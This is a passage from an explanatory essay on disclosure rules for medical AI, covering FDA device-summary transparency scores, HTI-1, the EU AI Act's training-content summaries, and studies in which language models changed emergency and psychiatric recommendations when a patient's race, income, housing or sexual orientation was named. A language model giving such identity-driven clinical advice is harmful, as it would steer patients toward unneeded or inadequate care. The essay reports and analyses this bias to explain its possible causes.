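Voluntary guidance seems to have helped slightly. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 device summaries on 17 points, including the source of the data and the patients' demographics. The average score was 3.3. It rose by about 0.9 points after the FDA and its partners published guidelines on good practice in 2021. More than half of the summaries reported no measure of performance.

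Journals haven't done much better. Most of the studies in the review of clinical models described earlier gave no breakdown by ethnicity. Commercial secrecy can't be the main reason, because researchers in most of these studies have no trade secrets to protect. Many hospitals record ethnicity badly or not at all, and some countries restrict its collection. A disclosure rule alone would not change either of these problems.

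### Language models with undocumented training data

General-purpose language models, such as those behind chatbots, fit these rules poorly. Clinicians use them to summarise records, draft letters and think through diagnoses. HTI-1's definition is broad enough to cover a language model that recommends treatment inside a certified record system. But a doctor who opens a chatbot in a web browser is working outside that system and sees no source attributes.

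Companies train language models on enormous collections of web pages, books and other text, and most publish few details about them. Even a complete list of documents would not answer the questions on a disclosure form designed for patient records. A developer cannot count patients by sex or race in a general web page about heart attacks, but a model trained on that page could still learn that the typical patient is a man with chest pain.

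Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training content. The summary lists major sources, such as large public datasets and heavily used websites, but it is not detailed enough to show how those sources portray different patients. In the United States, federal health officials are considering rules for medical devices that use generative AI. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

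Researchers can test a model's answers without access to its training data. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest such experiments. The researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real and half invented. Each case had 32 versions with the same medical facts. One version left out the patient's identity, and the others added a label such as the patient's race, income, housing or sexual orientation. The models gave more than 1.7 million answers in total.

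The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients labelled as having a high income. For patients with lower incomes, they often recommended too little testing, suggesting only basic tests or none.

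California's letter describes a smaller 2025 study of psychiatric cases, led by the Los Angeles hospital Cedars-Sinai. Two models suggested medication for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder only when the case did not state the patient's race. In depression cases that stated race, another model suggested guardianship, in which someone else makes decisions for the patient.

These experiments are good evidence that the identity label changed the advice, because everything else in the case stayed the same. They are weaker evidence about what would happen in a clinic, where a doctor reads the answer and a patient's identity usually comes with other information. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the size of the effects may have changed.

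According to the letter, the Cedars-Sinai study concluded that the models were biased because they reflected bias in the text used to train them. That is plausible, but an experiment that changes only the question can't establish it. Suppose a model recommends a mental health assessment to 5% of patients when their sexual orientation is unstated and to 30% when the case says they are gay. There are at least four possible explanations:

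- The training text contained stereotypes about gay people.
- The text accurately reported higher average rates of depression among gay people, and the model applied the average to a patient with a broken wrist.
- After the initial training, the company asked people to rate the model's answers, and they preferred answers that mentioned mental health.
- Written cases usually mention sexual orientation only when it is medically relevant, so the model treated the label as a hint.

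Only the first resembles the usual complaint about biased data, and even there the problem is what people wrote, not which patients a hospital sampled or tested. The second could happen even with perfectly representative research. The third comes from a decision by the company, which could change its instructions to the raters without collecting new text.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the training and keep the questions fixed. They could ask the same questions of an early and a finished version of a model when its developer releases both. If the gap appeared only in the finished version, the later training would be the more likely cause. Testing the effect of the original text would require training two models that differ only in that text. This is expensive, and few people outside the companies know what text the leading models were trained on.
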